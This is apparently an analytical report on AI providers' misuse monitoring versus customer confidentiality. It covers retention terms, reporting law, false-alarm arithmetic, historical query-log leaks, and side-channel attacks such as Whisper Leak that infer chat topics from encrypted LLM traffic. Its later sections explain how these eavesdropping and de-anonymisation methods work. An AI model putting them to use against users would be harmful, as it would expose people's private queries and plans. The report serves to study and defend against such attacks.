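# Can AI providers monitor for misuse without learning their sensitive users' intentions?

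## What an AI provider can see, and why it looks

Most organisations that use large language models send their text over the internet to a provider, such as OpenAI (maker of the GPT models) or Anthropic (maker of Claude), whose computers run the model and send back an answer. Those computers ordinarily need the text in readable form. Providers also use that access for misuse monitoring, which means looking for cyberattacks, weapons work and other uses that break their rules or the law.

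The arrangement is a bigger problem for a sensitive user than for someone who wants a recipe. A sensitive user is a government body or firm whose questions would help a rival, an adversary or an investor who learned of them. The query stream, meaning the whole sequence of requests with its timing and volume, can reveal much more than a single question. For example, a bank that spends two weeks asking about the debts, pension liabilities and major shareholders of one competitor is probably thinking of buying it.

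### The path of one request

Suppose an official in a finance ministry asks a hosted model to compare ways of restructuring the country's foreign debt. The official's computer encrypts the request before sending it. The network operator cannot read the words, but it can see which service the ministry is contacting, when, and how much data passes each way. An attack called Whisper Leak uses this kind of information to infer the topic of an encrypted chat.

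The encryption ends when a request reaches the provider, and another company may decrypt it on the provider's behalf. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses. The text then passes through the provider's systems unencrypted.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, and the contract determines who handles the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) when a customer buys Claude directly or through Microsoft's Foundry service. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Foundry itself and promises that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, but it runs its own abuse monitoring with its own reviewers.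 Buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft may well be worthwhile for a ministry that wants to keep its questions from OpenAI, but Microsoft's reviewers might still read them.

The model itself keeps nothing after it answers, but the systems around it often keep data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Anthropic's descriptions of its default do not quite match. The help article *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions. The developer documentation says that API features do not retain conversations by default, except with Anthropic's strongest models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. A careful customer would want the contract to state whether conversations are kept and for how long.

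Staff can open stored text. OpenAI limits access to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to specialised contractors, according to a passage from its privacy page that the archive ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Microsoft's reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They fetch it by request number from secured workstations, and a team manager must approve each access.

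Courts and governments see user data later, if at all. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 lists 75 government demands for the content of conversations, and the company disclosed data in 62 cases. In the first half of 2026 the number of content demands nearly doubled, to 146, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists another 620 for non-content data. Anthropic reported only two content demands for the second half of 2025 and complied with both. It also received seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep an account's data while the agency obtains a warrant or similar order. Data on a 30-day deletion schedule may therefore still exist when a court order arrives. Companies report national security orders, probably the channel that a foreign ministry cares about most, only after a year's delay and only as a range. For 2024 Anthropic reported between 0 and 99, so it may have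 received none.

An intruder may be able to take whatever data a company stores, without a legal order. As Andrew Ng points out in *How to Think About the Privacy of Cloud-Based AI*, trusting a company's privacy promise also means trusting that its systems are secure enough to keep it.

The answer then returns by the same path. In the ministry's case, it may reveal more than the question does, since it sets out the options in order.

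### Four things "the provider learns" can mean

Arguments about confidential AI often go wrong because people use "the provider can see it" for four different situations.

- **Reading.** A person at the company looks at the text.
- **Storing.** The company keeps a copy, whether or not anyone ever opens it.
- **Processing.** The company's software works on the text, as it must to produce an answer, and then discards it.
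- **Concluding.** The company receives or keeps a judgement drawn from the text, such as "possible malware development, high severity", without the text itself.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the arrangement that providers most often offer to cautious customers, the provider promises to keep no copy of the prompt or the response after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI personnel cannot review the content. The provider's software still processes all of the text, though, and the provider may keep some of the results. Under a ZDR agreement, Anthropic still retains the results of its safety classifiers, the automated programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspect.

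| Arrangement | Software processes the text | Company stores it | Staff can read it | Company gets conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Yes | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | Authorised staff and contractors | Yes |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Yes | No, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Those images | Yes |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Yes | No, except flagged content (up to two years) and where law requires | At most, what the company has kept | Yes |
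| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Yes | Not for abuse monitoring | No | Yes |

ZDR does not cover uploaded files or batch jobs at either company, because those features cannot work without storage. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw particular models from ZDR, after giving the customer written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

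Metadata, the facts about a request other than its content, gets even weaker protection. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but not where it stores account details, user profiles, billing records or usage statistics. Such records would show a jump in use by a ministry's sanctions office on a Sunday night.

Ng's letter ranks levels of privacy from "No Guarantees" up to "No Access", where the company cannot reach the data under any circumstances. Ng places many large cloud companies one level below the top, at "Limited Access", where nobody looks at the data unless a court order or a safety filter gives them cause. The scale is useful, but it leaves out what a company concludes from the data. A company could truthfully claim "No Access" to a defence ministry's prompts and still hold a dated list of the alarms they set off. The scale also doesn't separate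 processing data from storing it. Some engineers try to close this gap in hardware by running the software on machines that the operator is not supposed to be able to look inside, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

### Why providers look

AI providers monitor use mostly to enforce their own rules. Every large provider publishes a usage policy, and enforcement is routine and large-scale. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

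The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) adds one narrow duty, which is to report apparent child sexual abuse material once a company has actual knowledge of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the duty to child sex trafficking and enticement, and raised the maximum fine for a large provider's first wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. It also requires providers to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days.

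The same statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or scan for such material, but they must report any they find. OpenAI chooses to scan every image that customers submit, and it keeps suspect ones for manual review even under ZDR.

The number of reports is a poor guide to their usefulness. OpenAI filed 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Across all companies and the public, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing an investigator could act on.

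That statute does not require providers to report misuse involving biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary by de Mello Barreto (2025) from the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether the law should go further. American law already lets providers monitor their services on grounds such as user consent or the protection of their own property, and lets them warn the authorities when they reasonably believe that someone faces death or serious injury. But if the law stops there, a user banned by one company can move to another, so de Mello Barreto considers two stronger models.

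One proposal copies the child-protection statute and would require companies to report dangerous incidents to a central body, but not to search for them. Courts have accepted that structure because constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not private companies. But a company that must report whatever it finds may prefer to find less, and could move to encrypted designs that keep it from finding anything.

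The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report some of them. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. De Mello Barreto doubts that the precedent fully applies to AI. Conversations with an AI reveal far more than bank transfers do, and since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile-phone location records, the Court has given more protection to revealing data that third parties hold. The commentary therefore suggests scanning only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, banning bulk transfer of everything else, deleting data on a schedule, and barring the police from using the data for lesser crimes.

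Those safeguards suit a citizen who fears the state. They would do less for a bank that fears the provider's own staff, and perhaps nothing for a foreign ministry that fears American intelligence.

### How the looking works

The first tool is a classifier, which checks a single request as it arrives or the answer as the model writes it. Microsoft's filters work this way and can block text before the user sees it. To detect known abuse images, companies also use hash-matching, which checks a file's digital fingerprint against a list of fingerprints from such images. Neither tool needs a stored copy of the customer's text.

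Single-request checks can miss someone who splits the planning of an attack into questions that each look like homework, or who spreads them over several accounts. OpenAI concedes that its existing ZDR-compatible systems judge each interaction separately, and that harmful intent often becomes clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Catching such attacks requires cross-request detection. The usual method is to store logs and search them, which conflicts with ZDR.

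When Microsoft's software detects signs of recurring abuse, it selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, and people review it where necessary. Customers with highly confidential work can apply to switch off human review and the storage of their prompts and answers, though automated checks may continue. Microsoft warns that opting out may make detection less accurate, but doesn't say by how much.

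The provider's last step is to warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. A ban does not stop a determined person from opening another account.

### Why most alarms are false

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful users it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. When harmful users are rare, even a detector with excellent recall will usually have very low precision.

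Take a million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful users and 999,900 harmless ones. Suppose the detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest. It raises 100 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, about 100 false alarms for each true one, and its precision is 100 out of 10,099, or roughly 1%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful users, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

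precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This is the base-rate problem. Because *p* is so small, false alarms outnumber correct ones. Better recall cannot help, since recall in the example is already perfect, but lowering the false-alarm rate *f* can. At a rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms would be correct.

A second review is the usual way to reduce false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly confirms only 1 in 100 of the false alarms and misses none of the true ones, about 100 false alarms remain beside the 100 true ones. But the reviewer has to open the flagged conversations, and 99 of every 100 belong to people who did nothing wrong.

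False alarms are a particular problem for sensitive users because they send many requests, any of which could be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk is probably higher for a bank's security team or a defence ministry, because their legitimate work resembles the misuse the classifier is meant to detect. Under Anthropic's ZDR terms, a flag allows the company to keep a conversation for up to two years, so a false alarm itself breaches the customer's confidentiality.

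Providers publish little that would let an outsider work out their real precision. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals against bans and reversed about 1,000, or roughly 3%. That rate doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because most of the 690,000 banned accounts never appealed. Those accounts may have belonged to spammers with no case to make or to honest users who gave up.

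### What each side stands to lose

A sensitive user may fear exposure even if the provider is not malicious, because a curious employee, a stolen log, or a lawful order from a government on the other side of a negotiation could reveal their intentions. Microsoft also acknowledges that some customers do not have the right to let it store and review their data, and OpenAI reports that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. A provider that insists on reviewing data may lose such customers to a rival that does not, or to a model they run on their own machines, where no provider monitors their use.

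The harm to the public from not monitoring is harder to measure, because it consists mostly of events that have not happened. De Mello Barreto names two that would justify monitoring: help with making a deadly pathogen, and attacks on critical infrastructure, such as the 2017 attempt to use the Triton malware to disable safety systems at petrochemical plants in the Middle East. Exempting respectable institutions from monitoring would still leave a risk. Anyone with the password to a ministry's account could misuse it, and attackers who knew that providers never examined such accounts would have a good reason to steal one.

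Both sides have a case, and their needs may conflict less than they think. The bank mainly needs nobody outside to read or keep its questions. The public needs somebody to notice an attack in preparation and be able to stop it. That might require only a conclusion about whether an attack is being prepared, not the questions themselves, but the conclusion has to be right, and the arithmetic of false alarms makes that hard.

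## What search and database logs have revealed about users' plans

A bank's questions about a competitor's debts would seem to suggest a takeover. Outsiders can rarely check such a guess, because companies seldom publish what their customers look up. AOL, an American internet company, was an exception when it posted millions of its users' searches in 2006. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also published years of records of who had opened which company filings. In 2013, clients of Bloomberg, the financial data company, learned that its reporters could watch how they used its terminals. None of these cases involved AI, but in each of them somebody could compare queries with the facts about the person or firm that made them.

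### AOL's numbered users

At the end of July 2006, AOL posted a file of 21,011,340 searches made from 657,426 accounts between March and May. AOL hoped to help academic researchers, but anyone could download the file. AOL had replaced each account's name with a number. Each line gave that number, the words of the search and the time to the second, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). If the user had clicked on a result, the line also gave the website and its rank on the page.

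Within days, two reporters had identified one of the numbered users. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, describe a user who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several people with the surname Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. No single search identified her, but very few people live in Lilburn, have relatives called Arnold, and follow house prices in that subdivision.

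Removing names did not protect AOL's users because a user number still linked each person's searches. The World Privacy Forum contrasts the release with a court case from earlier that year, in which the Justice Department asked Google for the text of searches without user numbers. Even then, the judge worried about people who search for their own names. With the numbers attached, one careless search could reveal who had made hundreds of others. One AOL user pasted part of a password reminder, including their name, into the search box. The Forum worked out that user's home address, telephone number, medical problem and doctor from their other searches.

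AOL apologised and took the file down after about a week, but by then copies were circulating. Few people are known to have been identified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, confidentially named 10 to 15 of them to the regulator. These cases prove that the method worked, but we can't infer from them what share of the 657,426 accounts a determined searcher could have identified.

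The log revealed Arnold's identity much more reliably than her reasons for searching. She had looked up "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar" to reassure friends who had those complaints, but a reader might have concluded that she was seriously ill herself. A rival who read a company's searches could misjudge the reasons for them in the same way.

Searches can also expose people other than the searcher. The Forum points out that lawyers, doctors and debt collectors look up people to whom they owe confidentiality. A law firm that advises on mergers has the same problem, since its searches are about its clients' plans.

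### Downloads and trades on EDGAR

EDGAR is the SEC's free online library of company filings. From 2003, the agency logged the documents that visitors opened and published the logs with a delay of about six months. Each entry included the document, the date, the time and most of the reader's IP address, which identifies a connection to the internet. An IP address has four parts, each a number from 0 to 255. According to the SEC's list of variables, the agency published the first three and replaced the last with three letters. The same letters stood for the same number in every file.

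That consistency defeated the anonymization, much as AOL's user numbers had. There were only 256 codes to solve, and each solution applied to the whole log. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) published the complete table in *IQ from IP*. They then used a commercial register of IP address holders to look for the 2,000 largest investment institutions that report their holdings to the SEC. They found 779 of them, including Fidelity and Vanguard, though only about 70 in a typical quarter.

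Chen and colleagues focused on the reports that a company's insiders (its executives and directors) must file when they trade its shares. On average, an institution opened an insider report for 4.8% of the companies in its portfolio each quarter, and it tended to return to the same ones. It was 41 percentage points more likely to open a report for a company if it had done so the previous quarter. The gap was still about 26 points after controlling for differences between institutions and between companies.

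The downloads were also informative about trades, though less so. When an institution had opened the reports of insiders who were buying, the chance that it bought too rose from 51% to 59%, and when those insiders were selling, the chance that it sold rose from 47% to 55%.

The table below shows the study's best-known results, which compare returns in the following quarter with those of the institutions' other holdings, after adjusting for four common sources of risk. A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is usually taken as evidence that a result isn't due to chance.

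| What the institution did | Relative return, next quarter | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a report of an insider's purchase | +1.77% | 1.57 |
| Opened it and also bought the shares | +3.00% | 2.08 |
| Opened a report of an insider's sale | −1.14% | −2.71 |
| Opened it and also sold the shares | −1.89% | −3.50 |

The headline figure of more than 12% a year comes from purchases that accompanied a download, but the log doesn't record purchases. Someone with only the log would have seen a gain of 1.77% that could be due to chance, and a somewhat firmer signal for sales. The purchases behind the headline figure also made up only 0.68% of the institutions' assets.

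The main test also cannot show whether a download came before or after a trade in the same quarter, because institutions report their holdings quarterly. Chen and colleagues had daily trading records for 91 of the 779 institutions and found that most of the trading in those records came after the download. They also repeated the main test using downloads from an earlier quarter than the trades, and still found abnormal returns.

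*Hedge Funds and Public Information Acquisition* (2022) reports that hedge funds which download public filings go on to earn 1.5% a year more than funds that do not. Better funds may read more, but the same fund's trades in the same quarter also did better when it had downloaded filings. Chief Investment Officer's *Hedge Funds’ Information Advantage* describes a study by Fedyk, which found that when hedge funds' after-hours news reading rose by one standard deviation, their trading volume rose by just over 2% the next day. Prices also moved more, but the measure counts moves in both directions, so an observer could not have used it to decide whether to buy or sell.

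The EDGAR study closest to revealing a secret plan concerns activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to force changes on it. Once an activist passed 5% ownership, it had 10 days to tell the public. The share price usually jumped after the announcement, so advance knowledge was worth a lot of money. Ryan Flugum, Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther summarise their work in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020). They searched the log for investment firms that opened a target's filings within those 10 days after opening none in the previous 50 days, and that did so in at least two campaigns by the same activist.

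In one real but disguised example, an activist hedge fund made its last purchase of a company's shares, and the next day another fund suddenly downloaded that company's accounts. Eight days later the activist announced its stake and the shares rose 7%. The second fund had shown the same sudden interest in another of the activist's targets two months earlier, but never seemed to anticipate other activists' campaigns. Across the whole sample, when a fund with this pattern had downloaded a target's accounts, extra trading before the announcement was about 0.5% of the company's shares, and returns in the 10 days after it were 2.5 to 2.9% higher.

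The researchers conclude that activists leak their plans to friendly funds, which then vote with them. They don't claim that the leaks cause the higher returns. Their method relies on hindsight, because it starts from campaigns they already know happened, and with enough funds and campaigns, some would match twice by accident. The extra trading makes accident a less likely explanation. If they are right, the log revealed the plans of activists who may not have opened any documents themselves, because a friendly fund had opened them.

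### Bloomberg's reporters and their clients

Bloomberg sells financial data through its terminals and runs a large news service. In 2013 it had about 315,000 terminal subscribers, mostly traders, according to Newsday. That spring a Bloomberg reporter in Hong Kong asked the investment bank Goldman Sachs whether one of its partners still worked there, and mentioned that the partner had not logged on for some time. Carrier Management (2013) reported that Goldman then found that journalists could see far more than the bank had known, and that it complained.

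Accounts conflict over how much Bloomberg's reporters could see. Bloomberg confirmed that they had access to clients' log-on histories. CJR's *Audit Notes* (2013) quotes a New York Post passage in which Goldman insiders said that Bloomberg staff could also see how often a named employee had used particular functions. Matthew Winkler, the editor-in-chief, said that reporters saw only totals, comparable to how many times someone had used Word or Excel. But according to Fortune's *6 big unanswered questions in the Bloomberg spying case* (2013), former reporters said they could type in a person's name and see what types of thing that person had been looking at. Bloomberg maintained that nobody in the newsroom could see which articles a client had read or which securities they had viewed.

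It is also unclear how common the practice was. More than half a dozen former employees told The New York Times that Bloomberg had trained reporters to use the function for their stories (*Bloomberg Admits Terminal Snooping*, 2013). A spokesman denied that the company would have trained anyone to misuse client data.

Bloomberg's chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, called the access a mistake and ended it. After that, reporters could see only the customer data that clients could see, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg Under Fire for Terminal Breaches*. Doctoroff also appointed a senior executive to keep confidential client data away from the newsroom. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked Bloomberg what reporters might have learned about Fed staff's use of the terminals. Poynter reported that the New York Attorney General's office had asked questions too.

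In this affair, a reporter noticed that a user had stopped logging on and reasonably guessed that the person had left their job. The reporter didn't uncover a trade or takeover, but still got a lead from a log-on history, which is among the least detailed records a company can keep. Encrypting the connection would not have prevented this, because the reporter worked for the provider.

Bloomberg's log-on histories are probably the most useful comparison for AI customers whose provider promises zero data retention. The account and usage records that remain are much closer to those histories than to the EDGAR log, which recorded which company each reader was studying.

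### What AI chats add

When the provider keeps the text, an AI chat can reveal far more than a search or a download. A person who opens a company's accounts may want to buy the company, sue it, lend to it or write a thesis about it, and the log doesn't show which. Chat users often give their reason because the quality of the answer depends on it. An official who wants help with a negotiating brief has to explain what the government wants and what it would accept instead. Users may also paste in the plan itself for editing.

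Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to sort 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The typical user disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

The largest category, about a quarter of the flagged messages, was job and education, which is also likely to include information about employers' business. Account credentials made up 1.87%, or about 8,000 messages. An AOL user made a similar disclosure twenty years ago by pasting a password reminder into a search box.

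Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users openly described themselves and used Llama 3.3, a freely available model, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when every answer is right. The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. For most users, the first 5% of their history was enough to infer country and gender.

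The result for country is less impressive than it looks, because some messages that passed the filter may have named a city. The filter dropped messages that declared a user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but the methods section describes detecting place names as part of the audit of disclosures, not the filtering. Brazilians could also be identified by their Portuguese.

The model's errors followed stereotypes, so anyone who relied on its guesses would be wrong most often about people who least fit those stereotypes. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects. It got the nationality of about half of the Pakistanis wrong, frequently labeling them American or British. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

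Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian users, and chats were not clearly more revealing than searches. The ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference. Google searches did better on gender and income, and YouTube searches on religion, though most of the differences were small. But age and gender are a poor test of what makes chats different, since they can be inferred without the detailed explanations people write in chats. A test of whether chats reveal plans might give very different results.

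Chats can also identify a person by name, as AOL's searches did. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked through ChatGPT conversations in which the researchers had masked the explicit identifiers. The agent used hints about location and employer to find a broad set of candidates, then used the person's role and research topic to narrow the set to one group. Clues about publications left only a few people, and the agent settled on one by matching events in the chats to public career histories. The match was confirmed, but a single case doesn't show how often the method works. The agent did roughly what Barbaro and Zeller had done by hand, so the amount of work needed to identify someone may no longer protect anyone.

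Both studies concern individuals. An organisation's plans can be harder or easier to infer from its requests. Hundreds of employees may share one account, which mixes the important requests with many trivial ones. But when lawyers, accountants and press officers all start asking about the same company in the same week, their requests corroborate each other. Some requests will also mislead. For example, a defence ministry that runs war games has to write plans for its opponents, and plans of its own that it never intends to carry out.

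### From trades to state plans

The best evidence about a government body again comes from EDGAR. Li, Lind and colleagues (2018), in *Externalities of Accounting Disclosures*, identified downloads by Federal Reserve staff. Rice Business' *How Does The Fed Make Their Predictions?* puts the total at more than 169,000 filings between 2005 and 2015, from selected leading companies and financial institutions. The researchers measured the tone of those filings between one interest-rate meeting and the next. A more negative tone was associated with a more pessimistic Fed forecast of economic growth.

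The study firmly establishes which companies the Fed was watching, but it only comes close to revealing what the Fed was thinking. Companies write gloomier filings when the economy weakens, and the Fed might have made the same forecasts without opening any of them. A forecast is also not a decision about interest rates.

CFO reported that other researchers identified downloads by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, without using any data from the agency. A company that knew the agency was studying its accounts could start preparing for an audit.

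According to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015, since updated), the logs for 2020 to 2025 omit some information that the older ones included, partly because freedom-of-information law protects it. They also leave out searches from the SEC's own addresses. These omissions limit only what outsiders can see. Whoever runs the server can see the full addresses without having to decode them, and an AI provider has the same kind of access to its customers' accounts.

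Search and database logs have revealed people's identities, the interests of firms and agencies and, less reliably, trades. It is plausible to infer from these results that a government's AI queries would reveal its negotiating position or military plans, since the queries would contain much more than a list of downloads. However, no public case shows an AI provider exploiting a government's queries to learn its plans.

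The lack of a known case at an AI company is weak reassurance. Goldman Sachs learned what Bloomberg's reporters could see only because one of them mentioned it to the bank. A ministry would see no sign that an analyst at an AI company had read its prompts if the analyst kept quiet.

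## Whisper Leak: inferring the topic of a chat from encrypted traffic

An analyst at an AI company may be able to read a ministry's stored prompts, but someone who can only watch the ministry's internet connection has to work from the amount and timing of the encrypted data. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or used this information to detect chats about one chosen subject. In laboratory tests on 28 AI models, the method worked very well for most of them.

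Traffic analysis is the practice of inferring information from the size, timing and number of encrypted messages. Anyone on the path of the traffic can attempt it, including an internet service provider, a government that taps the provider's cables, or the owner of the Wi-Fi at a trade delegation's hotel. Neither the customer nor the AI company would notice, because the watcher does not have to break into anything.

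### Why a streamed reply leaves a pattern

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. McDonald told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that a token usually has one to seven characters, averaging about four and a half in English. Most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading.

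The service encrypts each piece separately. The usual encryption for web traffic adds only a fixed amount to a message's size, so a longer piece makes a larger packet. A watcher can therefore see the series of packet sizes without decrypting the text. One packet reveals little, but the whole series can be distinctive.

The gaps between packets vary too. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the draft is right, several tokens go out together; otherwise, the large model discards everything after the mistake. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive faster.

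### The studies of 2024

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from a series of token lengths. They report accurately reconstructing 29% of an assistant's responses and inferring the topic of 55%. Those figures are for the first sentence of each reply, where assistants often use stock phrases. For whole replies, the success rate was 38%.

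They also defined success generously. In one case they counted as a success, the real reply warned that alcohol can harm "liver function", but the reconstruction had "sleep patterns". An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, but not what the user was worried about.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used timing to tell medical conversations from programming ones. On freely available models that they ran themselves, they were right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on how the model had been sped up. On the ChatGPT website, where they also used packet sizes, they were right about 80% of the time from a single message. Guessing between the two topics would have been right 50% of the time.

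Their classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An eavesdropper might therefore have to keep collecting new training examples. Claude's timing stayed the same throughout that month.

### What McDonald and Bar Or did

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to each AI model 100 times. For comparison, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from a public collection of Quora posts and sent each one once. This produced up to 21,716 chats per model, each with one question and one reply.

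They then trained classifiers to separate the money-laundering chats from the others using only packet sizes and times. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had never seen replies to those exact wordings.

This kind of classifier gives each chat a score, and the eavesdropper chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a hit. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed targets. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the results at every threshold in one number, which is 100% for a perfect classifier. McDonald and Bar Or give 50% as the figure for random guessing.

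The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (The paper's text lists all 17 as above 98%, but its table shows four of them below that.) For most models, packet sizes were far more informative than times. With Mistral Large, for example, a classifier that used only sizes scored 100% after rounding, while the best one that used only times scored 64%.

The least exposed models were Amazon's Nova Lite (71%), Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro (both about 77%), and three versions of Google's Gemini (82 to 84%). Google sent its text in larger pieces, about 18 tokens at a time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini's score also depended on which company ran it, at 98.6% with OpenAI and 93.4% with Microsoft.

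### One chat in ten thousand

Nearly half the chats in the experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be on a real network. False alarms could then easily outnumber correct ones, as they do in misuse monitoring. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the precision for a mix of 10,000 unrelated chats to every one on the target topic. The columns below show precision when the classifier catches 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the target chats.

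| Models | 5% caught | 10% caught | 20% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, including GPT-4o mini (from OpenAI), Grok 2 and Mistral Large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 models, including GPT-4.1 mini (from OpenAI) and Qwen2.5 Plus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.2–10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini (from Microsoft) | 100% | 2.3–4.0% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 8 models, including GPT-4o (from Microsoft), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Amazon Nova | 0.1–2.3% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.1–0.8% | 0.2% or less |

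Suppose people in one country hold a million chats a day, about 100 of them on a subject the government has forbidden. If the classifier catches 20% of those with no false alarms, the police identify 20 chats a day. They miss the other 80, but a government that wants to frighten dissidents does not need to find them all. People who keep returning to the subject are at greater risk. If every chat had an independent 20% chance of detection, someone who had ten such chats would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once.

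The 100% precision figures are much less certain than they look. They are consistent with a test on about 2,343 unrelated chats, a fifth of the collection. If the classifier caught half the target chats, a single false alarm in that test would lower the estimated precision from 100% to 10.5%, which is exactly the figure for four of the models. So "100%" seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,300 tries.

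That is too few tries to establish what would happen in 10,000. When something never happens in *n* tries, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is about 13 in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the target chats would have about 65 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be anywhere between 1.5% and 100%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively. Microsoft also calls them projections, but its announcement still concludes that a government could reliably identify people who ask about sensitive subjects.

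Spies who watch a single institution would have better odds. Suppose they tap one ministry's connection, and one chat in a hundred is about the subject they care about. Even with 13 false alarms in 10,000, about 61% of the chats they flagged would be about that subject. This makes Whisper Leak a plausible threat to a particular ministry or bank, though it does not prove that the attack could monitor a whole population.

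### A topic or a stock answer?

The classifiers may have learned the traffic pattern of one stock answer instead of a topic. "Is money laundering unlawful?" will probably get much the same reply as "Is money laundering illegal?", so the 20 test versions differed little from those used in training. The unrelated questions were about topics like rainbows and coding bootcamps. Telling money laundering apart from tax evasion or fraud would have been a much harder test.

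*SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on a different attack, makes the broader criticism that classifiers of this kind depend directly on whether the user's prompt appears in the training data, because people can ask anything. Whisper Leak's tests on unseen wordings partly address this, but an eavesdropper still has to choose a topic in advance and gather examples of it. For example, someone watching a finance ministry would have to guess that it might be planning to restructure its debt.

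A real ministry's chats would also be messier than the laboratory ones. Officials paste in long documents and ask follow-up questions, and several may be using the same connection at once. McDonald and Bar Or did not test longer conversations, but they expect these would reveal more. In a larger experiment with 121,111 chats, their classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. But they acknowledge that mixed traffic and network noise could make the attack less effective.

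Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried finer distinctions in *NetEcho*, sorting medical chats by disease and legal chats by type of contract clause, with ten labels in each set. On traffic from GPT-4o's programming interface, their classifier was right 73% of the time for medical chats and 81% for legal ones, compared with 10% for random guessing if all ten labels were equally common. The researchers assumed, however, that the eavesdropper already knew which application the victim was using and which labels were possible.

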